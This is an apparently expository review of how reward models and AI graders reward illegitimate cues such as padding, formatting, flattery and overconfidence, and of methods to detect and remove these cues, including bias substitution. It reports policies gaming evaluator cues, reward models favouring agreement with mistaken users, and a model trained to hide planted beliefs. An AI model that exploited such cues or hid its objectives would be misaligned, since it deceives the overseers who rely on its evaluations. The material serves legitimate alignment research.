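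People can also regret a choice that involved no factual error. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of an angry email that the sender might later regret. The model should consider "how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences" or a chance to think, according to the Spec as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But a developer could impose its own taste by claiming to know what users would want on reflection. The Spec tries to prevent this by having the model raise such considerations without treating its prediction as a decision the user has made. An evaluator can apply the same rule by rewarding a response that mentions the likely regret and still drafts the email.

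The blender review needs a different reply, because its author may know all the facts and have no regrets. The developer can accept that the review is exactly what the user prefers and still refuse to reward it, since the evaluation can have purposes other than pleasing the user.

The critic still has a good case about presentation, because readers who know what they are getting should decide how long or formal an answer is. But that supports following each user's preference rather than the average preference of raters, which a reward model usually learns.

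### OpenAI's move from style rules to principles

Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec had more guidance on presentation than the current one. *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Express uncertainty" and "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits" among the defaults. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described a later version, which had a section on appropriate style with default guidance on formatting.

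In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the other four are avoiding harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to exercise good judgement where their instructions run out. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company retired most of the detailed style guidance, and models should now adapt their style to what people prefer. Objectivity remains a stronger default. Users can ask the model to take a side, but it shouldn't infer that they want this merely from what it thinks they would like to hear.

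Although the Spec describes how models should behave, not how evaluators should score them, a grader that applies it has to interpret the change. A fixed rule about length is easy to check but wrong for some users. A standard of "what people prefer" suits more users but requires evidence about each one, and if a developer takes that evidence from raters' average approval, the length bonus returns. The default on objectivity suggests that it is also safer to judge style by what the user has asked for than by guessing what would please them.

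The revision also shows how much it matters what a developer classifies as style. Mowshowitz objects that the retired guidance included instructions to love humanity and be curious, which he doesn't consider style. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A grader also needs difficult examples, such as a padded answer with a good source. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it strikes.

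## How illegitimate cues are detected

An evaluator that learned from people's choices may use cues that its specification doesn't allow. A developer can start looking for these cues in the evaluator's past verdicts.

### Regression on measured cues

Suppose a grader has passed or failed a large number of answers, and a program has measured several cues in each one. Logistic regression estimates how the chance of a pass varies with each cue:

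P(pass) = σ(β₀ + β₁c₁ + β₂c₂ + … + βₖcₖ)

Here c₁ to cₖ are the cues, σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model, and each β is a fitted coefficient. If the grader compares two answers, each c is the difference in that cue between them. The imprints in Revel and colleagues' audit come from a linear version of this formula, with scores in place of verdicts.

A coefficient β is easier to interpret as an odds ratio, e^β. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) calculated odds ratios for RewardBench 2 (Malik et al.), a benchmark that labels every response "chosen" or "rejected". In its Focus subset, the odds of being rejected were 6.39 times as high for responses of more than 300 words as for shorter ones. A regression on that cue alone would give β ≈ 1.85. About 82% of the longer responses were rejected, which implies that about 42% of the shorter ones were.

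A regression can mislead when it omits a variable. In the earlier example of 100 answers, 45 of the 50 long ones contained a necessary step, but only 5 of the 50 short ones did. Suppose a grader passes 90% of answers with the step and 20% of answers without it, whatever their length. It will pass 83% of the long answers and 27% of the short ones. A regression on length alone gives β = 2.58, as if being long multiplied an answer's odds of passing by 13. Adding the step to the regression reduces the coefficient for length to zero. Anyone who hadn't measured the step would wrongly conclude that the grader favored long answers for their length.

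Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, produced this error on purpose. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had a reward model score all the reviews. The first letter should make no difference, but a simple comparison of average scores made starting with a vowel appear to lower them, more so as the researchers added more typos.

Regression on a dataset's labels is weaker evidence still, because it doesn't involve an evaluator. Ravuru and Srivastava trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same examples to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. In that data, the combination of common words in the first sentence and "no" or "none" in the second had an odds ratio of 5.39 for the label "contradiction". Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability of "contradiction" by about 7 percentage points but had no detectable effect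 on RoBERTa.

### Editing one cue at a time

A counterfactual edit tests whether the cue itself affects the score. The effect is the average change:

effect = average of [r(x, y with the cue) − r(x, y without the cue)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and r is the evaluator's score. An effect of 0.5 means adding the cue raises the score by half a point on average. Measuring this effect doesn't require a list of the other cues, provided that the edit doesn't change them.

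Edits meant to change one feature of a response often change others too, because developers usually have a language model make them, and language models tend to tidy up the text. In one experiment with typos, GPT-4o corrected the spelling even though it was told to change nothing else. One misspelled review began with "It" and scored −7.6, while GPT-4o's rewrite began with "Great" and scored −5.6. Starting with a vowel therefore seemed to lower the score by 2 points, but the corrected spelling may have contributed to the difference.

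Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting twice. GPT-4o changed the second version back to begin with "It", and this third version also scored −5.6. Neither rewrite contains typos, so comparing them gives the correct estimate of zero. Across all the reviews, the estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers had added.

A second rewrite that reverses the first also shows whether the edits have side effects. If the edits changed only the cue, the scores should return to their original values. In a test with positive and negative sentiment on a public preference dataset, the final scores differed noticeably from the originals.

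The correction works if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the edit, and if they add the same amount to the score with or without the cue. Length can easily violate the first condition. A model that makes an answer more helpful will often make it longer, and it may shorten the answer again when asked to make it less helpful. The two rewrites then differ in length too, so the measured effect of helpfulness includes the effect of length.

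Another check is to use several rewriting models. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used three from different companies, because an effect that appears with all three is less likely to come from how one model rewrites text. People can also check the edits. Ravuru and Srivastava had a person review 100 edits that an AI checker had accepted. The cue was gone in 98, and the correct label still applied in 94.

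Reading the edits matters even when AI judges approve of them. In *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), AI judges rated the edits above 9 out of 10 on average. One edit was meant to add a request for clarification to an answer about waves, but it replaced "Are there water waves on the moon?" with a question about which type of wave the user meant. The reward model's score rose by about 2.5 points, and some of that rise may have come from deleting the irrelevant question.

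### Finding cues that nobody listed

Regression and editing both require someone to name the cue first. Ravuru and Srivastava automated this step. In their method, a language model reads small batches of examples without their labels and writes each pattern it finds as a short program, such as a test for more than three bullet points. The programs then run on the whole dataset. The method keeps a pattern if it predicts a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.

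This procedure, run separately on the six subsets of RewardBench 2, recovered patterns of length, formatting and refusal language, although nobody had specified them as targets. In the Focus subset, responses with more than three bullet points had an odds ratio of 6.11 for "rejected". The odds ratios for "chosen" were 2.83 for section headings in the factual accuracy subset and 25.5 for apologetic language in the safety subset. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived.

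The paper describes these results as recovering known biases of reward models, but this part of the study did not test any reward models. The odds ratios describe the benchmark's labels. In Focus, most of the long responses were rejected ones, so a reward model that favoured long responses would do worse there.

Wang and colleagues searched for biases in Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model that then ranked first on RewardBench 2. They wrote prompts on 20 topics, and a language model looked at several responses with their scores and suggested features that the high-scoring ones shared. The researchers tested each suggestion by editing responses, kept the most promising and asked for variations on them, then repeated the process. They counted a feature as a bias if the reward model preferred responses with it but Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred responses without it.

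This left 17 candidates in 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 of them passed a strict final test on new prompts. The oddest finding was that the reward model often preferred responses with three spaces between words, a cue that a person probably would not think to test. The search found it by accident, after a typo in one sampled response led the language model to suggest typos as a feature, then repeated words, then extra spacing. Typos and repeated words lowered the score, but extra spacing raised it.

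He et al. trained an explainer model to explain a reward model's choices. The explainer reads a high-scoring and a low-scoring response and names behaviours that might account for the difference. A second model adds each behaviour to the low-scoring response and removes it from the high-scoring one. An explanation passes if the low-scoring response's score rises and the high-scoring response's score falls. The researchers then trained the explainer to favour explanations that pass.

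Even after this training, only 38% to 48% of its explanations passed both tests on new pairs, depending on the models involved. Edits that moved the scores at random would pass about 25% of the time, so passing on one pair is weak evidence for a behaviour, and passing repeatedly on different pairs is much stronger evidence.

The researchers applied the explainer to 50 response pairs that a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B had scored. After filtering the explanations with edits and grouping similar ones, they had six candidate mechanisms, which they later used to retrain reward models:

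- padding the answer
- using polished, expert-sounding language
- repeating the user's details back to them
- adding neighbouring topics
- using more decisive wording
- giving precise-looking figures for uncertainty

Fifty pairs is a small sample, so the list may well be incomplete.

### Searching for failures and looking inside the model

Researchers can also search for wrong scores without specifying a cue. REFORM, the method in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), uses a language model that has learned to write good responses. The model proposes several likely next words at each step, and the search picks one that keeps the reward model's score low while the text stays fluent. If the search works, it produces a good response with a low score. To find bad responses with high scores, REFORM reverses the search and uses a model trained on flipped preferences.

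REFORM found failures for good responses more effectively than random edits or asking a language model to vary particular attributes, but the simpler methods did about as well for bad responses. REFORM produces failing examples but doesn't identify what they have in common, so someone still has to propose a cue and test it with edits.

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for cues inside a reward model. Each of the reward model's thousands of activations usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe these activations using a few features from a much longer list, and to rebuild them from that description. Because it can use only a few features at a time, many features come to represent something recognizable, such as a web address or the phrase "I don't know". Researchers can then switch a feature off and see how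 the reward model's score changes, without rewriting the response.

Looking for internal features that affect the score has partly worked on reward models, also called preference models. In one built on an older open model, features for web addresses and repeated text lowered the score, and features for telling users they were right raised it. But switching these features off usually removed only part of the difference in score between two responses. Wang and colleagues also looked for undesirable features that raise the score. This worked less well than their main method, but they still think it deserves more study.

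### Tests with a planted bias

Researchers can test a detection method by planting a bias, because they know what the method should find. Wang and colleagues modified a reward model to give a fixed bonus for either lists, headings, or openings such as "Sure". They also added random noise to the scores. A language model could still suggest the right feature when the noise was much larger than the bonus.

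This result is less impressive than it sounds because, if the scores contained so little information, the model was probably relying partly on prior assumptions about what reward models might score highly, and lists and cheerful openings are obvious guesses. Success was highest when the sampled responses included a fair share both with and without the feature. The success rates are rough because the researchers ran only ten trials per condition.

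Ravuru and Srivastava tested a film-review classifier in which they expected to find no shortcuts. Words such as "terrible" predict the reviewer's opinion, with average odds ratios of about 5, but they also express that opinion, so a good classifier shouldn't depend on any particular one. When they edited these words out while preserving the opinion, the classifier's probabilities moved by less than one percentage point on average, and none of the 13 patterns they tested counted as a shortcut.

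Other planted-bias tests use ordinary language models instead of evaluators, but they show how audits can fail. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), an AI auditor questioned models with a hidden preference. In roughly 25% of sessions, it reported a bias towards nuclear energy that nobody had planted. If each session independently had a 25% chance of this false alarm, ten sessions would produce at least one 94% of the time. The paper therefore counts how many sessions report the same bias. This helps, but a mistake that recurs in a quarter of sessions could still be accepted if the required number of matching reports is low.

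*Diff Mining* (2026) examined a model with 52 planted false beliefs about what reward models prefer, which it had been trained to hide. One was that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. Comparing word probabilities revealed "chocolate" and several other clues to these beliefs. Using Spanish text for the comparison revealed colour words, which matched a planted belief about Spanish responses. A developer who audits an evaluator only in English could miss a cue of this kind.

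Access to a model's internals doesn't always help. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), all three internal tools helped an AI auditor recover planted racial biases, but one made the auditor worse at recovering age biases. Models with a planted gender bias also revealed less about it when they had kept more of their original chat quality. Tests on clumsily planted biases may therefore overstate how well a detection method would work on natural ones.

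### False alarms, coverage and cost

| Method | Likely false alarm | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | A cue that accompanies something unmeasured | Cues nobody measured | Very low |
| Edits, as in Reber and colleagues | A side effect of rewriting | Cues nobody named | About $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice |
| Pattern search by Ravuru and Srivastava | An accident of the dataset | Anything a short program can't express | Under $10 for a run on 5,000 examples, including edits |
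| Repeated search by Wang and colleagues | A good feature that Claude dislikes | Rare cues, and biases that Claude shares | Mainly calls to Claude |
| Explainer by He and colleagues | A chance change in one pair's scores | Behaviours absent from the sampled pairs | Training an explainer and testing its explanations |
| REFORM, by Pathmanathan and Huang | A "good" response that the search has made bad | The common cause of the failures | No calls to a larger model during the search |
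| Sparse autoencoders | A feature that people misinterpret | Cues spread over many features | Training a second network on the model's internals |

Some cues are accidents of the dataset. In one subset of RewardBench 2, the names of the Harry Potter school houses had an odds ratio of 3.60 for "chosen", which the researchers attribute to the topic of a few questions rather than a general bias. Testing edited responses on an actual reward model would be an easy way to rule out such patterns. A developer can therefore use a broad search to suggest cues and save careful editing for the ones that seem important.

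### Deciding whether a detected cue is illegitimate

Even the best edit can show only that an evaluator depends on a cue, not whether the cue is legitimate. In the safety subset of RewardBench 2, refusal phrases in reply to requests about personal information had an odds ratio of 161 for the "chosen" label, the highest in the study. Ravuru and Srivastava list this as a spurious feature, although refusing such requests is often right. The apology "I'm sorry" is a better candidate for an illegitimate cue, and a developer could test whether an evaluator depends on it by deleting it and keeping the refusal.

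Wang and colleagues use Claude to make most of this judgement, then check the results by hand. Claude may share some of the reward model's biases, and the search will miss those. It can also flag behaviour that some developers would want. For example, one of the 17 candidates was advising a user distressed by a conspiracy theory to talk to a mental health professional. Whether an evaluator should reward that advice depends on what the developer wants the system to do for such users.

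The uncertainty figures on He and colleagues' list need the same kind of judgement. In their example, a user asks what accuracy to expect from an updated model, and the edited answer adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" to its estimate of 70%. Nothing in the question supports that range, so the evaluator has no reason to reward it. A range the system had calculated from repeated runs would be useful.

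## Methods for removing a cue

A developer can remove a cue they consider illegitimate by changing the examples that an evaluator learns from, adding a penalty during training, editing the activations of the finished model, or giving an AI grader better instructions. They can also leave the evaluator unchanged and correct the ranking it produces. Each method has to separate the cue from the useful information that accompanies it, and each relies on a different assumption to do so.

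### Changing the training examples

Length and content usually vary together in preference data, so one remedy is to add pairs in which only one of them varies. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) made two kinds of pairs. In the first kind, only the length differs, for example because a rewrite adds or deletes filler. In the second, the content differs but the length stays roughly the same, for example because a rewrite replaces a specific fact.

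Researchers started with 50,000 pairs in which the winning response was longer, and used GPT-4o-mini to write variants that produced about 945,000 new pairs. They then scored the variants with an existing reward model. They counted the model's preference on a pair as biased by length if changing only the length reversed it more than half the time, which happened for 47% of the pairs.

Suppose the reward model prefers a long response A to a short response B, but prefers B once A is cut to B's length. Kim and colleagues add a training example in which B beats the shortened A. They also add examples in which A beats a worse version of itself that is just as long.

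The method assumes that a rewrite can change length without changing content, and that any preference between two equally long responses reflects content. The second assumption is risky because the new label comes from a reward model, not from a person or a fact check. If the reward model scores one response higher for its confident wording, training on the new example teaches a preference for confident wording.

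Retraining raised the reward model's accuracy from 24.9% to 49.3% on pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter response, so the model had lost most of its preference for length but was no better than chance at recognizing the better response. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 71.8% to 49.1%, and its average over four categories was 50.6%.

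A policy trained on this reward model still improved. Its win rate against a fixed opponent was 32.6%, compared with 28.5% for a policy trained on the original reward model, and its responses were little more than half as long. Perhaps the policy improved because padding no longer raised its reward, but the experiments don't test that explanation.

An earlier method avoids rewriting altogether. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, mixed responses from different prompts and labelled the new pairs by three rules:

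- If both responses were written for the prompt, the original winner still wins.
- If only one was written for the prompt, that one wins.
- If neither was, the result is a tie.

A long, neatly formatted answer about bicycle tyres loses to a short, plain answer when the question is about loans. The method also works for unnamed cues, because any property that doesn't depend on the prompt will appear in losing responses too. It assumes that even a rejected response is an acceptable answer to its own prompt.

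The crude reward model that detects only length shows how much this can help. In the roughly 700,000 original pairs, the longer response won about 60% of the time, which gives a length bonus of 0.41. If a developer adds 1.7 million mixed pairs in which length doesn't predict the winner, the longer response wins about 53% of all pairs and the bonus falls to 0.12. The bonus stays above zero because the original pairs are still in the data. Those are also the only pairs that compare two relevant answers, so the mixed pairs give little evidence about whether a padded answer should beat a concise one.

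Liu and colleagues ended up with 2.4 million pairs. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat comparisons but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning.

### Adding a penalty during training

Another approach keeps the examples and changes what the training program minimizes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort responses into groups by length, or by another cue, and penalize the reward model when its scores are distributed differently across the groups:

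loss = preference loss + λ × (total difference between the groups' score distributions)

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. The researchers tested the method by planting a cue. Each prompt contained a question and a user's tentative answer, and "Yes, you are right." opened 80% of the winning responses and 20% of the losing ones. They trained policies and drew 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of the prompts. The penalty reduced this to 62.6%, and a version that applies the penalty separately to winning and losing responses reduced it to 19.8%. The tentative answers were always correct, so the test shows that the method can suppress a stock phrase but doesn't show whether it stops a policy from agreeing with users who are wrong.

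A penalty for length requires an estimate of how length affects the score, and the simplest estimate is a straight line. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that the relation is curved. Scores rose steadily with length among short responses, levelled off among longer ones, and sometimes fell slightly among the longest.

Suppose a reward model adds one point as a response grows from 50 to 150 words and nothing after that. A penalty of 0.01 points per word cancels the bonus up to 150 words. But a 400-word response loses another 2.5 points for its last 250 words, which earned no bonus.

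Their method, FiMi-RM, learns the curve in three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, with its length bias.
2. Train a small network to predict the reward model's scores from length alone.
3. Continue training the reward model on the preference data, with a penalty for any correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. The two models take turns, eight training steps each, so that the curve stays up to date.

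The winning response was longer in 58% of Zhao and colleagues' test pairs. FiMi-RM became less accurate on those pairs and more accurate on the rest, and its overall accuracy fell slightly. Zhao and colleagues argue that it fell because the model lost a shortcut, not because its judgement got worse. But the drop could also reflect the loss of useful information, as with the corrections that Bu and colleagues tested.

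Both penalties assume that quality is unrelated to the cue. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the necessary step appeared mostly in the long ones. An evaluator that gave one point for the step and ignored length would average 0.9 on long answers and 0.1 on short ones. Both methods would penalize this evaluator even though it judges correctly.

Applying the penalty separately to winners and losers can avoid this. If people always chose answers with the step, every winner would score 1 and every loser 0, whatever their length, so there would be nothing to penalize. But this relies on correct labels. When Wang and colleagues trained models to classify film reviews, the separate penalty lowered accuracy on all three cues they tested, while the simpler penalty raised it. Fawkes and Evans also proved that even perfect statistical independence would not guarantee that the cue has no effect.

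A developer can also strengthen a legitimate signal instead of penalizing an illegitimate one. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a small network to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from the response. Addressing the prompt should make the reconstruction easier, while padding the response shouldn't. During training, the reward model learns more from pairs of responses in which the preferred one also fits the prompt better. Its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%.

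The network picked an original response over a stylistic rewrite up to 87.7% of the time, but it did no better than chance at distinguishing preferred responses from rejected ones. It therefore measures little besides relevance. Refusals of dangerous requests can also look irrelevant, so Lu and colleagues turn off the network's signal when it conflicts too strongly with the label.

### Editing the finished model

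Retraining is expensive, and many developers use reward models that someone else trained. They can instead change the model's activations while it scores a response.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, look for individual neurons that track a cue. Using 500 examples, they found the neurons whose activations correlated most strongly, positively or negatively, with each of five cues: length, number of paragraphs, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. Their method, CIRM, fixes each of those neurons at its median value, so that the neuron gives the same signal for every response. This assumes that the neurons carry little other information. CIRM changed 1.7% of the neurons in a reward model called GRM and 0.085% in another called FsfairX.

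The table compares CIRM to a length penalty, which subtracts 0.001 points per character. The middle columns show accuracy on RewardBench. For the last column, each reward model picked the best and worst of five responses to each prompt in a large set.

| Reward model | Accuracy when the better response is longer | Accuracy when it is shorter | How often the pick was longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 89.9% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
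| GRM with length penalty | 88.1% | 91.0% | 25.7% |
| GRM with CIRM | 90.2% | 89.4% | 51.7% |
| FsfairX | 95.1% | 77.9% | 63.2% |
| FsfairX with length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 41.1% |
| FsfairX with CIRM | 95.3% | 78.0% | 63.4% |

The length penalty overcorrected GRM, which initially had only a slight preference for length. Shinoda and colleagues present CIRM as a way to avoid such trade-offs, but with FsfairX it avoided them mainly by changing very little, and the reward model still favoured longer responses as often as before. Policies trained on FsfairX's choices still did somewhat better with CIRM, so the improvement must have come from something other than a weaker preference for length.

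Fein and colleagues remove a direction instead of individual neurons. A reward model's last layer represents a response as a long list of numbers, h, and computes the score from it. To find the direction for length, they average h over verbose correct answers, subtract the average over concise correct answers to the same questions, and scale the result to length 1. This gives p. They then remove the part of each response's h that lies along p:

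h_null = h − (p·h)p

Here p·h is the sum of the products of matching numbers. The method assumes that a single direction captures most of the cue.

Suppose h has only two numbers and the score is their sum. Verbose correct answers average (4, 3) and concise correct ones average (1, 3). The difference is (3, 0), which scaled to length 1 gives p = (1, 0). A verbose wrong answer at (4, 1) scores 5 and a concise correct answer at (1, 3) scores 4, so the wrong answer ranks higher. For the wrong answer, p·h = 4 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 4, and subtracting 4 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 1). The same calculation changes the correct answer to (0, 3). The scores are now 1 and 3, so the correct answer ranks higher.

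The projection causes a problem if the first number also reflects useful detail. For example, suppose a thorough correct answer at (4, 3) explains an exception that the concise one leaves out. It would originally score 7, compared with 4 for the concise answer. After the projection, both score 3, so the explanation no longer raises the score.

Subtracting only half of the component is a possible compromise:

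| Answer | Original score | Half removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough and correct | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Concise and correct | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Verbose and wrong | 5 | 3 | 1 |

With half removed, all three answers are in the right order. The right fraction to remove depends on the model. Fein and colleagues attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to answers, then measured the correlation between the label a reward model favoured and whether the answer was correct. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the whole component raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, removing the whole component lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half left it unchanged. Confidence labels apparently carried useful information in the second model.

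The projection worked for three biases and not for two others:

| Bias | Result |
|---|---|
| Length | In the older DeBERTa model, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07 |
| Hedging | All five models penalized hedges less, and they still preferred direct answers on questions they could judge correctly |
| Position in a list of options | Scores depended less on position in three of the five models |
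| Agreement with the user | The models agreed less with mistaken users only at a cost, such as agreeing less with users who were right |
| Resemblance to a particular model's style | Fein and colleagues argue that no single direction can capture it |

Removing the first three together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. With the length projection, the share of correct picks in best-of-64 selection on school mathematics rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

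The projection works poorly for agreement with the user because whether agreement is desirable depends on the prompt. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model could otherwise judge correctly, the five models sided with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. A good evaluator should side with the user when the suggestion is right, but the projection removes the same direction from every response, whether the suggestion is right or wrong.

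All five reward models gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text whose style was typical of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. Style is hard to separate from content, and a developer would first have to decide which model's style to remove.

### Giving AI graders better instructions

Many developers can use AI graders only through another company's service, so they can't retrain or edit them. They can still change the prompt or combine several verdicts. Soumik compared nine such strategies on five graders, using 400 pairs of chatbot answers with human votes, 200 trick pairs in which the worse answer looks more appealing, and a set of pairs built to isolate particular biases.

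The strategies included a scoring rubric, a request to reason step by step, and a second judgement of each pair with the answers swapped. If the two verdicts disagree, the grader declares a tie. Combining all three strategies improved agreement with people the most. The table shows each measure before and after. The last column is the earlier padding score, where a positive number means the grader favours padded answers.

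| Grader | Agreement with people | Accuracy on trick pairs | Preference for padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% → 69.5% | 74.0% → 78.0% | −0.12 → +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% → 71.0% | 80.0% → 81.0% | +0.24 → +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% → 69.5% | 66.5% → 53.5% | +0.44 → +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% → 65.7% | 73.4% → 65.3% | −0.04 → +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% → 65.5% | 83.5% → 76.5% | +0.40 → +0.32 |

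The benefit depended heavily on the grader. Claude gained 11.5 points of agreement and GPT-4o gained less than one, and the gains for the two Gemini models were almost as far apart. Only the gains for Claude and Gemini Flash remained significant in both of Soumik's analyses after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiments date from spring 2025, so newer graders may respond differently.

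Some graders came to agree more with people while relying more on length. Under the combined strategy, four of the five graders favoured padding more, including all three that gained most in agreement. With only 50 padded pairs, the smaller changes may be due to chance, but no strategy reduced the preference for padding in every grader. A developer who measured only agreement would have concluded that the prompt removed bias.

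Swapping the answers also explains much of the lost accuracy on trick pairs. One answer in each of those pairs is clearly better, so a tie is always wrong. People called 24% of the ordinary pairs ties, so some of the gains there may come from graders declaring ties more often. Step-by-step reasoning without the swap was safer. It raised accuracy on trick pairs for four graders, taking Claude from 74% to 87%, and left the fifth unchanged. It also did the most to weaken the preference for Markdown formatting, though Claude's only fell from 0.68 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 is neutral.

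To remove formatting as a cue, Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same format before grading. This is more reliable than asking the grader to ignore formatting, but it discards tables and lists that a user may have asked for.

### Correcting a ranking instead of the evaluator

AlpacaEval is a public benchmark in which an AI grader compares a chatbot's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The grader tends to favour longer answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate. Liu and colleagues describe the correction as a logistic regression that predicts the grader's verdicts with length as one of the variables. In simplified form:

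P(win) = σ(a + b × difference in length)

The length-controlled win rate is σ(a), the win rate predicted for answers of equal length. Suppose a chatbot wins 60% of comparisons when its answer is 100 words longer than the opponent's, and 50% when the lengths match. If nearly all its answers are 100 words longer, its ordinary win rate is close to 60%, but its length-controlled rate is 50%.

This correction is convenient for comparing finished chatbots because it needs no access to the grader and no new verdicts. But the grader favours length as much as before, so a policy trained on its verdicts would still learn to write longer answers. The correction also discounts any facts in the extra 100 words.

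The two win rates can therefore move in opposite directions. When Shinoda and colleagues added the length penalty to GRM and trained a Llama model on its choices, the length-controlled win rate rose from 37.5% to 44.5%, the ordinary win rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2%, and the answers became 28% shorter. Whether the policy improved depends on whether the missing text was padding, which neither win rate measures.

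Length-controlled win rates are also the main evidence that several of these removal methods produce better policies. These win rates adjust for length but not for the grader's other preferences, such as bold text, so a policy can raise its length-controlled win rate by writing shorter responses with more formatting.

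## When removing one cue shifts reliance to another

When a developer suppresses one illegitimate cue, the training pressure can shift to another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They point to a precedent in image recognition, where training a classifier to ignore one known shortcut made it rely more on another that nobody had labelled.

### Why training pressure can move

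Cues tend to occur together. Hedges add words, for example, so a reward for length is also a small reward for hedging. Removing the length bonus reduces a policy's incentive to hedge.

A simple model that Lamparth and colleagues use makes it possible to calculate the effect. Each response has a length, a level of confidence and a quality, all normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator adds one point per unit of each. Training raises the policy's score but penalizes it for moving away from its starting point, and β sets the strength of that penalty. The average of each property then shifts by

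shift in property j = (1/β) × Σₖ (correlation of j with k) × (points per unit of k)

Suppose that, among the starting policy's responses, length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence and 0.3 with quality, and confidence and quality are uncorrelated. With β = 1, training then raises confidence by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and quality by 1 + 0.3 = 1.3.

If the developer removes the length bonus, training raises confidence and quality by 1 unit each. Compared with responses from a policy trained on the original evaluator, the new policy's responses are 1 unit shorter, 0.5 units more confident and 0.3 units lower in quality.

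The corrected evaluator still adds one point per unit of confidence. A developer who checks it on the audit set will find that, as intended, it no longer relies on length and its reliance on everything else is unchanged. The policy became more confident because the length bonus had been limiting its confidence.

### Five outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify the removal of a cue by comparing two policies, one trained on the original evaluator and one on the corrected evaluator. They check whether true reward rose and whether the average level of any other illegitimate cue changed.

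| True reward | No other illegitimate cue moved | Another illegitimate cue moved |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Successful removal | Success with a side effect |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Bias substitution (neutral) |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

In the simple model, the outcome depends on how length correlates with the other cue (ρ) and with quality (σ) in the starting policy's responses. Removing a one-point length bonus changes the other cue by −ρ/β and quality by −σ/β. Quality therefore rises only if longer responses were worse in the starting policy (σ is negative), and the other cue stays the same only if ρ is zero. In the example, ρ was −0.5 and σ was 0.3, so removing the bonus increased the other cue and lowered quality, which is harmful bias substitution.

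The classification counts a change in either direction as a "side effect", even if the policy became less overconfident. It also uses averages, so it would miss a policy that became more confident in its wrong answers and less confident in its right ones by the same amount.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

To test for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open 3-billion-parameter model, with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. The reward was the score from Skywork-Llama-8B minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each penalty with four random seeds, for 12 runs in all.

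They then gave each model 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and asked it to state the probability that its answer was right. They also tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. In the table, discrimination is the chance that a model states higher confidence in a random correct answer than in a random wrong one.

| | Starting model | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
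|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Training without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. The steady MMLU results suggest that the models had not lost general ability. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

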